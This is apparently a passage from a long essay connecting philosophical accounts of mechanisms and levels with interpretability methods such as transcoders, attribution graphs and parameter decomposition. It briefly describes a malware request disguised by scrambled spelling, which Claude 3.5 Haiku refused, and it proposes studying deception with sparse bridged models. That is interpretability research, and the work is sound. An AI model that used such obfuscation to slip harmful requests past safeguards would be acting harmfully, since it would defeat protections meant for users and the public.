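Heads and circuits fit the definition best. In an induction circuit, the previous-token head records which token came before each position, and the induction head uses that record to find a match. Both steps take place within the circuit's continuation of the sequence and contribute to it.

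Whether a circuit is at a lower level than a behaviour depends on how much of the behaviour it explains. Here S is the model, and ψ might be completing the name "Dursleys". If the induction circuit is one of several contributors, its activity is a component of the completion and is one level down. But researchers often propose a circuit as the entire mechanism of a behaviour. The circuit's activity and the behaviour are then the same thing described in two ways, as the beating of a heart is the organised movement of its chambers. The circuit therefore adds no level of its own, and its heads are one level below the behaviour.

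The last step, from the model's behaviour to the agent, meets the definition whenever the behaviour contributes to what the agent does, but many of a model's behaviours will not contribute to a given task.

### Moving the top of the hierarchy

Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test. The agent consists of a language model, a control program and a folder of files. The model writes a command, the control program runs it and adds the result to the model's context, and this repeats until the test passes. The first result is an error message containing a file name, which the model's next command has to include.

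If we take the top activity to be predicting the next token, S is the model during a single pass, and its output is a list of probabilities. The induction heads that copy the file name from the error message are components, because they raise the probability of the right tokens. So are any heads that help the model predict the wording of a polite remark before the command. The control program is not a component, because it is outside S and only supplies the input.

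If the top activity is repairing the program, S is the whole agent over many passes, and the list of components changes:

| Activity | Component in predicting the next token? | Component in repairing the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads copy the file name | Yes | Yes, if the repair depends on it |
| Other heads help predict a polite remark | Yes | No |
| The software picks one token from the probabilities | No | Yes |
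| The control program runs the command | No | Yes |
| The error message stays in the context | No, it is part of the input | Yes, as part of the agent's memory |

The heads that predict the polite remark are now like Eric's hair. They are part of the model, which is part of the agent, but they don't contribute to the repair.

The agent's memory for the file name is a new component with unusual boundaries, made up of some text in the context and the heads that retrieve the name from it. Craver similarly describes a synapse as part of one cell, part of another and the gap between them, which form a single component because together they transmit a signal.

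The induction heads' place in the second hierarchy depends on how one describes the task. If the model misspells the file name, the control program returns an error and the model can try again, so the heads' copying might affect only how long the repair takes. Copying would then be a component of repairing the program within three commands, but perhaps not of repairing it eventually.

The way models are trained makes this change of top activity easy to overlook. Keller and Eisenmann describe how developers first train a model to predict the next token, then fine-tune it to follow instructions, produce responses that human raters prefer and reason before answering. The fine-tuned model still outputs a probability for every possible next token, so in a sense it still predicts the next token. But an inspector who listed the components of next-token prediction would leave out the control program,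 which determines what the agent can do to the files.

### Whether levels depend on perspective

If investigators choose the activity at the top, the hierarchy below it may seem to be partly their own creation. Dewhurst and Isaac (2020), in *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, argue that it is. Their target is the view that once someone has specified a mechanism, there is a fact about how it divides into levels. They think Craver can't combine this view with his claim that functions depend on perspective. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

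1. To find a mechanism's parts, an investigator first has to attribute functions, which pick out certain causal interactions as the relevant ones.
2. Things that interact in these ways are at the same level, because causation operates only within levels.
3. Once one level is fixed, the investigator finds the others by taking its members apart or by grouping them into larger units.
4. The attribution of functions therefore determines the hierarchy, and if functions depend on perspective, the hierarchy does too.

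Dewhurst and Isaac argue that the gears of a grandfather clock stand out as parts because we think of the clock as keeping time. To the objection that anyone can see the gears, chains and weights without knowing what the clock is for, they reply that one could just as well divide it into left and right halves, or into metal and wooden parts. If we used the clock as a doorstop, other properties would be relevant.

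Dependence on perspective causes trouble mainly when the resulting hierarchies do not all fit together into one. Dewhurst and Isaac offer an example from neuroscience. Neurons usually signal to one another across synapses, and on that analysis the sending and receiving neurons are at the same level. But groups of neurons also generate an electromagnetic field that can alter the firing of a single neuron, an effect called ephaptic coupling. Its role in healthy brains is disputed, although Chiang and colleagues reported in 2019 that slow waves of activity could spread through hippocampal tissue they had cut to rule out synaptic signals. The field is at a higher level than the neurons that generate it, yet it interacts with a single neuron, so the field and that neuron should be at the same level.

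The paper states the realist's requirement formally. Let F(x), the family of x, contain everything above or below x in a chain of parts and wholes. Let P(x), its peer group, contain everything linked to x by a chain of causal interactions. Realism about the hierarchy then requires that

for every x, F(x) and P(x) have no member in common

The requirement fails if neuron a sends a signal across a synapse to neuron b and also helps to generate a field E that acts on b. E is in a's family because a's activity is part of the field, and it is also in a's peer group because a interacts with b and b interacts with E.

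The simplest of Craver's possible replies is that synaptic transmission and ephaptic coupling are two phenomena, each with its own hierarchy. In *Levels* he already allows that a cell can be a component in some hippocampal activities and not in others. Dewhurst and Isaac (2021), in *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, block this reply by making both processes contribute to one phenomenon, the firing of a particular neuron as part of a computation. They also present the realist view as following naturally from what mechanists generally say, and no longer attribute it to Craver himself.

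Craver could instead reject the second step. He defines levels by the relation between a component and a whole, and gives no importance to whether two things are at the same level. If so, an interaction between two things would imply only that neither is a component of the other. In the example, the field acts on b, which is not part of the field. A neuron that both helps generate the field and responds to it is a harder case, but its earlier firing could be part of the field's activity and its later firing an effect of that activity.

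This reply is consistent, but it creates a problem for Craver and Bechtel's earlier argument that apparent causation between levels always breaks down into causation within a level plus relations between parts and wholes, because that argument depends on some notion of a shared level.

A third option is to give up the claim that functions depend on perspective. If evolution selected synaptic transmission for passing signals and did not select ephaptic coupling for anything, the synaptic hierarchy could be the real one. Dewhurst and Isaac disagree about this option. One accepts that levels depend on perspective, and the other prefers to look for an objective account of functions.

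A transformer raises a similar puzzle. The vector at B's position is a sum that includes the previous-token head's output. One can say that the previous-token head acts on the induction head, which makes them peers, or that the whole vector does, which makes the previous-token head's output part of one of the peers. Unlike in the brain, there is only one causal route, because the previous-token head's output affects the induction head only as part of the vector. The two descriptions are therefore compatible, but nothing in the network makes either one the correct hierarchy.

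Replying to a commentary by Denis Martin, Craver writes that a mechanism has no uniquely correct number of levels, because the number depends partly on investigators' techniques, their background theories and how strongly things must interact to count as one part. This is already a modest explanatory pluralism. Dewhurst and Isaac allow that facts about composition and causation can be objective even if levels are not.

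### Whether levels do any work

The word "level" may be unnecessary if the objective facts concern only parts, wholes and causes. Eronen (2013), in *No Levels, No Problems*, reaches this conclusion from examples in the retina, where rod and cone cells contain ion channels of the same type that do the same job. On the mechanistic account, a channel in a rod and a channel in a cone are subcomponents of different components, so they are in no sense at the same level, a result Eronen finds implausible.

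Loosening the definition does not help much. If two things in a mechanism share a level whenever neither is a component of the other, then a cone cell is at the same level as a channel inside a rod cell, and as every part of that channel. If only direct components share a level, meaning those that are not parts of an intermediate component, then a single photon striking a rod cell is at the same level as the cell's outer segment, although they differ in scale by a factor of at least ten million.

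Eronen's other main example concerns causation. When a rod cell signals to the next cell, glutamate molecules from packets in the first bind to sites on receptors in the second. The molecules and binding sites are subcomponents of different components, so they should be unable to interact if causation occurs only within a level and such subcomponents do not share one. The induction circuit has the same structure. Part of the previous-token head's weights writes "preceded by A" into the residual stream, and part of the induction head's key matrix reads it. These parts belong to different heads, and an explanation of the circuit has to include their interaction.

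Eronen proposes replacing levels with composition (what is part of what) and scale (size, speed or the strength of interactions). Craver told him in correspondence that he no longer thinks a criterion for being at the same level is necessary, only one for being at different levels. Eronen doubts that it makes sense to speak of levels at all without a criterion for being at the same level.

Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, adds that Craver's definition doesn't produce neat levels even in Craver's own example of spatial memory. NMDA receptors in different kinds of neuron belong to different submechanisms, so no single molecular level contains them all. Eronen also searched ten years of *The Journal of Neuroscience* and found the phrase "cellular level" in fewer than 3.5 per cent of roughly 16,500 papers. This is weak evidence that neuroscientists don't rely on levels, since they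 can use an idea without using a particular phrase for it. Eronen also agrees that their explanations refer to parts within parts.

Adopting Eronen's proposal loses little when describing neural networks. Every entry in the table above concerns whether one activity is part of another and contributes to it, and none requires counting levels. The count would also depend on how detailed the description is, since one researcher might go straight from attention heads to the model's behaviour while another puts two circuits in between. An inspector therefore learns more from being told which activity a component contributes to than from being told that it is "low-level".

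## Methods for dividing a network into parts

Before assigning functions to a network's parts, researchers must decide what the parts are. They first tried using the architecture's own units, namely neurons, attention heads and layers. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this early work to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which treats single neurons as the basic units of the nervous system. But many artificial neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Superposition is a likely cause. Attention heads are often polysemantic too, and a whole layer does so many things that no single function describes it.

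These units can also be too small, because a single computation may be spread over many neurons, several heads or even several layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, concede that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but object that it is needlessly long and uses polysemantic parts. A neuron is easy to pick out and find again, but a description of what it contributes would have to cover every unrelated thing it responds to. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn better parts from data, or to train networks whose neurons make better parts.

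### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its input is an activation vector x from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 10. It turns x into a much longer list f of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec f + b′

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training minimises

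loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sum over i of |fᵢ|

The squared error measures how far x̂ is from x, the sum penalises active features, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild x from dense mixtures of features that meant nothing individually. The trained autoencoder provides a dictionary of directions, one for each column of W_dec, and a short list of the directions present in any activation vector.

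The rebuilt vector always contains some error, which affects everything the model computes afterwards. Researchers at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4. When they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as it had after 10 per cent of its original training computation, a figure cited in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). The drop in performance is smaller than this figure suggests, because late training uses a lot of computation for small improvements, but it shows that the part of the activations the autoencoder misses matters to the model. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, since larger dictionaries tend to split a broad feature into several narrow ones.

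### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point. It can show that a feature for legal language is active after layer 10, but not how the model produced that feature. A transcoder has almost the same form, but it predicts an MLP layer's output vector from its input vector, again through a long list of mostly inactive features. Each transcoder feature is therefore a small step in a computation, reading one direction from the input and writing another to the output.

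Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder at Anthropic. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x(l) is the residual stream at layer l and y(l) is the true MLP output there, then

features: a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

reconstruction: ŷ(l) = sum over k from 1 to l of W_dec(k→l) a(k)

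JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

loss = sum over l of ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖² + λ × sum over all features i of tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

where dᵢ joins all of feature i's write directions into one vector and c is a constant. The tanh function rises and then levels off at 1, so a very strong feature costs little more than a fairly strong one. The penalty therefore comes close to counting active features.

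Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active at each token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, they needed 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and the error was 21.7 per cent. When they replaced every MLP layer of the 18-layer model with the transcoder's output, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because the team had kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still quotes a figure of about 50 per cent.

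A replacement that disagrees with the original this often is a poor guide to it. The team therefore built a more exact replacement for each prompt they wanted to explain, and drew an attribution graph from it:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns and the denominators of its rescaling steps, and treat them as constants from then on.
2. Replace each MLP layer with the transcoder features plus an error term, which is the difference between the true output and the reconstruction.
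3. Make a node for each input token, active feature, error term and likely output token.
4. Draw an edge from node s to node t with the weight A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t), where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up the linear routes from what s writes to what t reads.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

Because the attention patterns are constant and the features replace the MLP layers, each feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. For example, if two sources have activations of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −0.3 respectively, their edges are 1.0 and −0.3, and the feature receives 0.7. The graph for a prompt that introduces the "National Digital Analytics Group" and begins its acronym with N has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions,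 and these activate a feature that promotes "DAG".

With the error terms added, the replacement matches the original model's output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input, because the error terms are computed for that input. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

### What the graphs leave out

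An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one ends there. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two scores for how much of a graph's influence avoids error nodes. Completeness is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their importance. Replacement is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through no error node. In a chain of five steps where 90 per cent of the influence at each step comes from features, completeness is 0.9 but replacement is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

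Long chains are therefore a disadvantage. On one representative prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for separate transcoders for each layer. Cross-layer features shorten the paths, which probably accounts for much of the difference. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders.

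Errors are worst on unusual inputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware disguised by scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. In the graph, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the features behind the refusal got their input or tell what the model had recognised.

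The graph also doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it can't show that an induction head attended there because "Aunt" came just before. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, say that later work has made progress on attention patterns, but that superposition across heads usually keeps the resulting circuits from being simple.

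Even where there are few errors, the replacement model may reach the right output by different steps from the original. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders produce a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapses them into features at layer 1. If the original model strengthens the signal layer by layer, this shorter path is easier to read but misrepresents the process. Ameisen and colleagues checked for such mismatches by making corresponding changes to both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Individual links were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another and the effect of removing the earlier feature.

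Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models, and other groups have since trained their own transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Training a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight processors. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports a replacement score of 0.617 and completeness of 0.902 for its best version. These scores depend on the model, the prompts and the number of active features, so they can't be used to rank the two methods. In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to normal when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

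The main weakness of the graphs for separate assessment is that each covers only one prompt, so a clear account of one refusal does not show how the model handles harmful requests in general. The transcoder's weights apply to all prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues found them harder to interpret than the graphs because many connect features that have no meaningful relationship (interference weights).

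### Splitting the weights

Transcoders approximate a network with another network of a different form, which could learn computations that the original doesn't perform. Braun and colleagues proposed decomposing the original weights instead. They treat all the weights as one long vector and look for component vectors that add up to it, only a few of which matter on any input. For example, if weights scattered over several layers store the fact that the sky is blue, a single component vector could contain all of them. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network uses this fact.

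Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) splits a trained network's weights into components. For each input in a set, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the k most important components and adjusts them so that the output matches the original. Further penalties make the components sum to the original weights and discourage components that span many layers or directions. APD recovered the known internal structure of three toy networks with small errors. One network computed more functions than it had neurons, and another spread its functions over several layers.

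APD would be very hard to use on a real language model. Each component takes as much memory as the entire network, someone has to choose k in advance, and gradients are often poor estimates of what would happen if a component were removed. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with these problems by splitting each weight matrix W into much smaller pieces:

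W ≈ sum over c of U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece, or subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix formed from two vectors, U_c and V_c. Given an input x, it multiplies U_c by the dot product of x and V_c and adds the result to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix being decomposed has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaces gradients and a fixed k with small networks trained to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g_c(x), a number from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask m_c, drawn at random between g_c(x) and 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 stays whole and one with importance 0 can have any fraction removed. Training minimises the resulting change in output while pushing the importance values towards zero, so a subcomponent gets a high value only if removing parts of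 it would change the output.

A two-by-two matrix is enough to show how this works. Let

W = diag(2, 3) = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ

with U₁ = (2, 0), V₁ = (1, 0), U₂ = (0, 3) and V₂ = (0, 1). With masks, the matrix becomes diag(2m₁, 3m₂), and on the input (1, 0) the output is

(2m₁, 0)

The output does not depend on the mask m₂, so removing part or all of the subcomponent U₂V₂ᵀ has no effect, and its causal importance on this input is 0. The mask m₁ has to stay at 1 to keep the output at (2, 0), so the causal importance of U₁V₁ᵀ is 1. On the input (0, 1) the two values are swapped, and on (1, 1) both are 1.

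The best division depends on the inputs. If the only inputs were (1, 1) and (1, −1), both subcomponents would be important for both inputs. A better division would use U₁ = (1, 1.5) with V₁ = (1, 1), and U₂ = (1, −1.5) with V₂ = (1, −1). These also sum to diag(2, 3), but each input needs only one of them. The method divides the weights according to how the network uses them on particular data, so someone who wants parts for a safety claim has to decompose the network on data that the claim covers.

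### The adversarial step

Random masks can miss bad decompositions. Suppose someone adds two useless subcomponents to the example, diag(5, 0) and diag(−5, 0), which cancel, so the sum is still W. On the input (1, 0), removing both leaves the output at (2, 0), but removing only the negative one changes it to (7, 0). A test that always removed both would wrongly count them as unimportant.

Random masks would easily detect this case, but not one with many small errors. With 100 such pairs of 0.05 and −0.05, most of the errors cancel under random masks, and the total is typically about 0.2. Masks chosen to keep every positive piece and remove every negative one produce an error of 5.

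Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for harmful masks. It requires the parts to have four properties:

- **Parameter-faithful:** they sum to the original weights.
- **Minimal:** as few as possible are causally important on any one input.
- **Mechanistically faithful:** every subset that includes the causally important parts is sufficient to produce the output.
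- **Simple:** each part involves as little computational machinery as possible.

The adversarial step enforces mechanistic faithfulness. For each batch of text, the importance network sets the permitted range of every mask, from g_c(x) to 1. An optimiser then adjusts the masks within these ranges to maximise the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the masked model's predictions and the original model's. Training changes the subcomponents and importance values to reduce this divergence. It also uses random masks, as SPD does, and keeps a leftover matrix, W minus the sum of the subcomponents, so that the subcomponents and the leftover add up exactly to W. A penalty keeps the leftover small, and the masks may always remove it.

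Limiting each subcomponent to rank one makes it fairly simple, but two unrelated computations that write in the same direction can still share a rank-one matrix. VPD discourages this with a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent matters. One subcomponent that is fully important on 200 tokens has a penalty of 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530. Two subcomponents that are each fully important on 100 tokens have a combined penalty of about 1,332, so splitting reduces the total.

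Requiring every subset to work rules out a decomposition with a separate component for each training text, where each component reproduces the right output on its own text and is marked as unimportant on all others. Such a decomposition would fit the training data perfectly but reveal nothing about the network. It fails VPD's test because the masks can switch on the components made for other texts, which would ruin the output.

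The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If the subcomponents in S₁ are enough for input x₁ and those in S₂ are enough for x₂, then S₁ and S₂ together should still give about the right output on both. Researchers could then combine explanations of single inputs to support broad claims. Attribution graphs based on transcoders don't allow this.

### VPD on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on general text. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out those that turn tokens into vectors and back. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and an average of 205 mattered at each token.

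The original model's prediction error was 2.71. Removing only the leftover matrix raised it to 2.72, which corresponds to 82 per cent of the training computation. Applying random masks raised it to 2.84, or 27 per cent, and keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised it to 2.94, or 12 per cent. These figures compare well with the 10 per cent for the GPT-4 autoencoder, especially since VPD replaced nearly the whole network and the autoencoder replaced only one layer. The comparison is loose, however, because the models differ greatly in size and training.

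For a closer comparison, the team trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the prediction error less than the transcoders did, under all three ways of counting parts. However, VPD is trained on the final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to match activations at each layer. When the team gave all the methods the same objectives, VPD no longer did better in every case, though it still did better when tested on an objective other than the one used in training. Its parts were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary transcoders, provided the team ignored importance values below 0.1.

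VPD's most distinctive results concern attention. The score that decides how much one position attends to another is, apart from an adjustment for distance, an exact sum over pairs of subcomponents:

score = sum over c and d of (V_c · x) × (U_c · U_d) × (V_d · z)

Here x is the vector at the current position, z is the vector at the earlier position, and c and d index the query and key subcomponents, respectively. Researchers can therefore examine which pair of query and key subcomponents made a head attend where it did. Attribution graphs with frozen attention cannot show this.

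One head in the second layer puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, so by the usual standard it is a previous-token head. Researchers using VPD found a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that produce this behaviour together, and both have weights in several heads. When they removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. In this model, then, a part of the attention layer that spans several heads produces the attention to recent tokens, and the head with the highest previous-token score contributes only some of it.

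Another query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It responds strongly to the verb in "she is", but usually has no causal importance there. It matters mainly when the verb follows "it" or "there", because two key subcomponents respond to those words and supply the match it needs. A description of only its response to the verb is isolated in Craver's sense, because it leaves out this dependence on the keys.

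Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether they understood a part well enough to change it. They chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained small conventional adjustments to the same matrix. One trained on 10 examples did better than the hand edit on the surrounding text but caused more unwanted changes elsewhere. One trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. They admit that they picked a favourable case, since few subcomponents had such a specific function.

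The decomposition is also less robust than its training objective suggests. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, so removing supposedly unimportant parts had ruined the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, because an extensive search can combine tiny, irrelevant effects in unused parts of the network, but they have not settled how much robustness is enough. This is a serious gap for a safety claim, because the guarantee that explanations can be combined depends on robustness.

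A case study of a model closing an angle bracket in a mathematical expression shows how misleading a weaker test can be. Keeping only the subcomponents needed under the simplest masking gave a 14-part circuit that predicted the bracket correctly but failed completely under adversarial masks. Removing the second layer's attention contribution from the original model cut the probability of the right bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, so the computation relied on much more than the circuit showed.

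Other limits are more basic. Bushnaq and colleagues still use attribution graphs, which track influence between subcomponents but don't specify the function that connects them, so nobody can compute the output from the graph alone. They also lack a general measure of how simple a part is, and use rank and frequency as stand-ins. The network that predicts causal importance is itself a trained transformer, so identifying which parts matter depends partly on a second opaque model.

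### Training a network to come apart

All of these methods look for parts in a trained network. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights from that of a full network to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited activations so that about a quarter were nonzero.

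The sparse models learned to predict Python code, and the team tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the team searched for a circuit, meaning the smallest set of nodes that could do the task to a fixed standard. A node is a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes. To test a set of nodes, the team replaced every other node's activation with its average over the training data. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same prediction error. Removing only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on its task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

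The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The neurons and attention channels involved have 41 edges in total, so most of their edges play no part in this task. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data.

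Researchers could also predict failures from another circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket. Long lists did cause this error, both in the original model and in dense models of similar ability. The prediction held beyond the examples used to find the circuit, which is the kind of support a boundary statement needs.

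*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of dense models.

At a fixed total size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding width while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, but the larger model takes more computation. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect these models ever to match the strongest ones.

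They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar attempt to change whether a line of code ends in a colon had a weaker effect. They propose training bridged models on narrow behaviours such as refusal or deception, without having to imitate the entire dense model.

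### How far the methods reach

The success rates in the last column of the table can't be used to rank the methods, because they measure different things. For example, reproducing half of a model's next tokens isn't directly comparable to performing one simple task almost perfectly.

| Method | Unit | Largest model reached | Share of behaviour recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Direction in activation space | GPT-4, one layer | Equivalent to 10% of training computation |
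| Cross-layer transcoder | Feature that reads at one layer and writes to that layer and later ones | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Same top token on 50% of fairly hard prompts, in the 18-layer model |
| APD | Vector spanning all the weights | Toy networks | Known structure recovered with small errors |
| SPD | Rank-one piece of a weight matrix | One layer of GPT-2 small; mainly toy networks | Known structure recovered in toy networks |
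| VPD | Rank-one piece of a weight matrix | 67 million parameters | Equivalent to 8–27% of training computation, depending on the masks |
| Weight-sparse training | Neuron or channel, joined by single weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Chosen standard met on simple coding tasks; no figure for general text |

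## Testing whether a part contributes to a behaviour

Once researchers have divided a network into candidate parts, they have to find out which ones contribute to the behaviour they want to explain. Some will be like Eric's hair, which is inside the pool team but has no bearing on its victory. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test of relevance that philosophers call mutual manipulability. To establish that X's φ-ing is a component of S's ψ-ing, it is enough to show that:

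1. X is part of S;
2. some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing; and
3. some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

If neither kind of change is possible, X's φ-ing is irrelevant. If only one is, the question stays open.

Biologists run both kinds of experiment. The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when someone touches its head. To test whether the sensory neuron ALML contributes to this response, an experimenter can disable the neuron and touch the head, or touch the head of an intact worm and record from the neuron. Recording alone can mislead. Blood flow in the brain increases when people perform mental tasks, but Craver excludes it from the mechanism because preventing the increase does not stop them from performing the tasks.

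### Whether anyone can intervene on a whole

Craver took his notion of a change from James Woodward's theory of causation, in which X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X. If one switch turned on both a fan and a heater, the warmth of the room would not show that the fan gave off heat.

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that condition 3 can never meet this requirement, because the behaviour of a whole cannot differ unless the behaviour of its parts differs too. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched because certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. On Craver's account, a botanist who touches the plant changes the release of the ions by changing the folding. But the release of the ions is part of the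 folding, so any touch that changes the folding must also change some of its parts, and it doesn't do so by way of the folding, just as the switch that turns on both appliances doesn't turn on one by way of the other.

They conclude that, within Woodward's theory, Craver's test implies either that nothing is a component of anything or that being a component is a kind of causation, which most mechanists deny. They propose repairing the test by using this difficulty as evidence. If nobody can change the whole without also changing some of its parts, the best explanation is that the parts' activities make up the whole's activity.

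Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, accept that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its own parts, but deny that biologists were ever doing so. They describe the phenomenon as a process that begins with an input, ψ_in, and ends with an output, ψ_out. Tapping the worm's head is an intervention on the input, which is an ordinary cause of what the neuron does next. An investigator then has enough evidence that X's φ-ing is a component if four conditions hold:

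1. When she supplies ψ_in but prevents X from φ-ing, ψ_out changes or fails to occur.
2. When she stimulates X to φ, ψ_out occurs.
3. When she supplies ψ_in and ψ_out follows, X φs.
4. The φ-ing that she prevents or stimulates is of the same kind as the φ-ing that she records, and its values overlap with the recorded ones.

The last condition, matching, excludes effects that never arise in normal operation. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster. Extreme stimulation can make it fire so fast that it dies, but no amount of brushing could, so the neuron's death is not part of how the worm responds to touch. If all four conditions hold, X's φ-ing lies causally between the input and the output, and Craver and colleagues hold that this is what makes something a component.

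Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that this gives up what made the original theory interesting, because explaining a whole by its parts becomes just a form of causal explanation. They add that tapping the worm's head doesn't change the relation between input and output, and that changing it would require rewiring the worm's brain. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, describe Baumgartner and Casini's own account as the view that we posit constitution because it best explains why nobody can break the coupling between a mechanism and its components.

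The causal version is good enough for inspecting neural networks. If an inspector knows that a component lies on the path from prompt to answer, it makes little practical difference whether philosophers call the relation causal. Baumgartner and Casini's other objection, that the four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, matters more. Inspectors often want to rule parts out, and failing the conditions doesn't show that a part is irrelevant.

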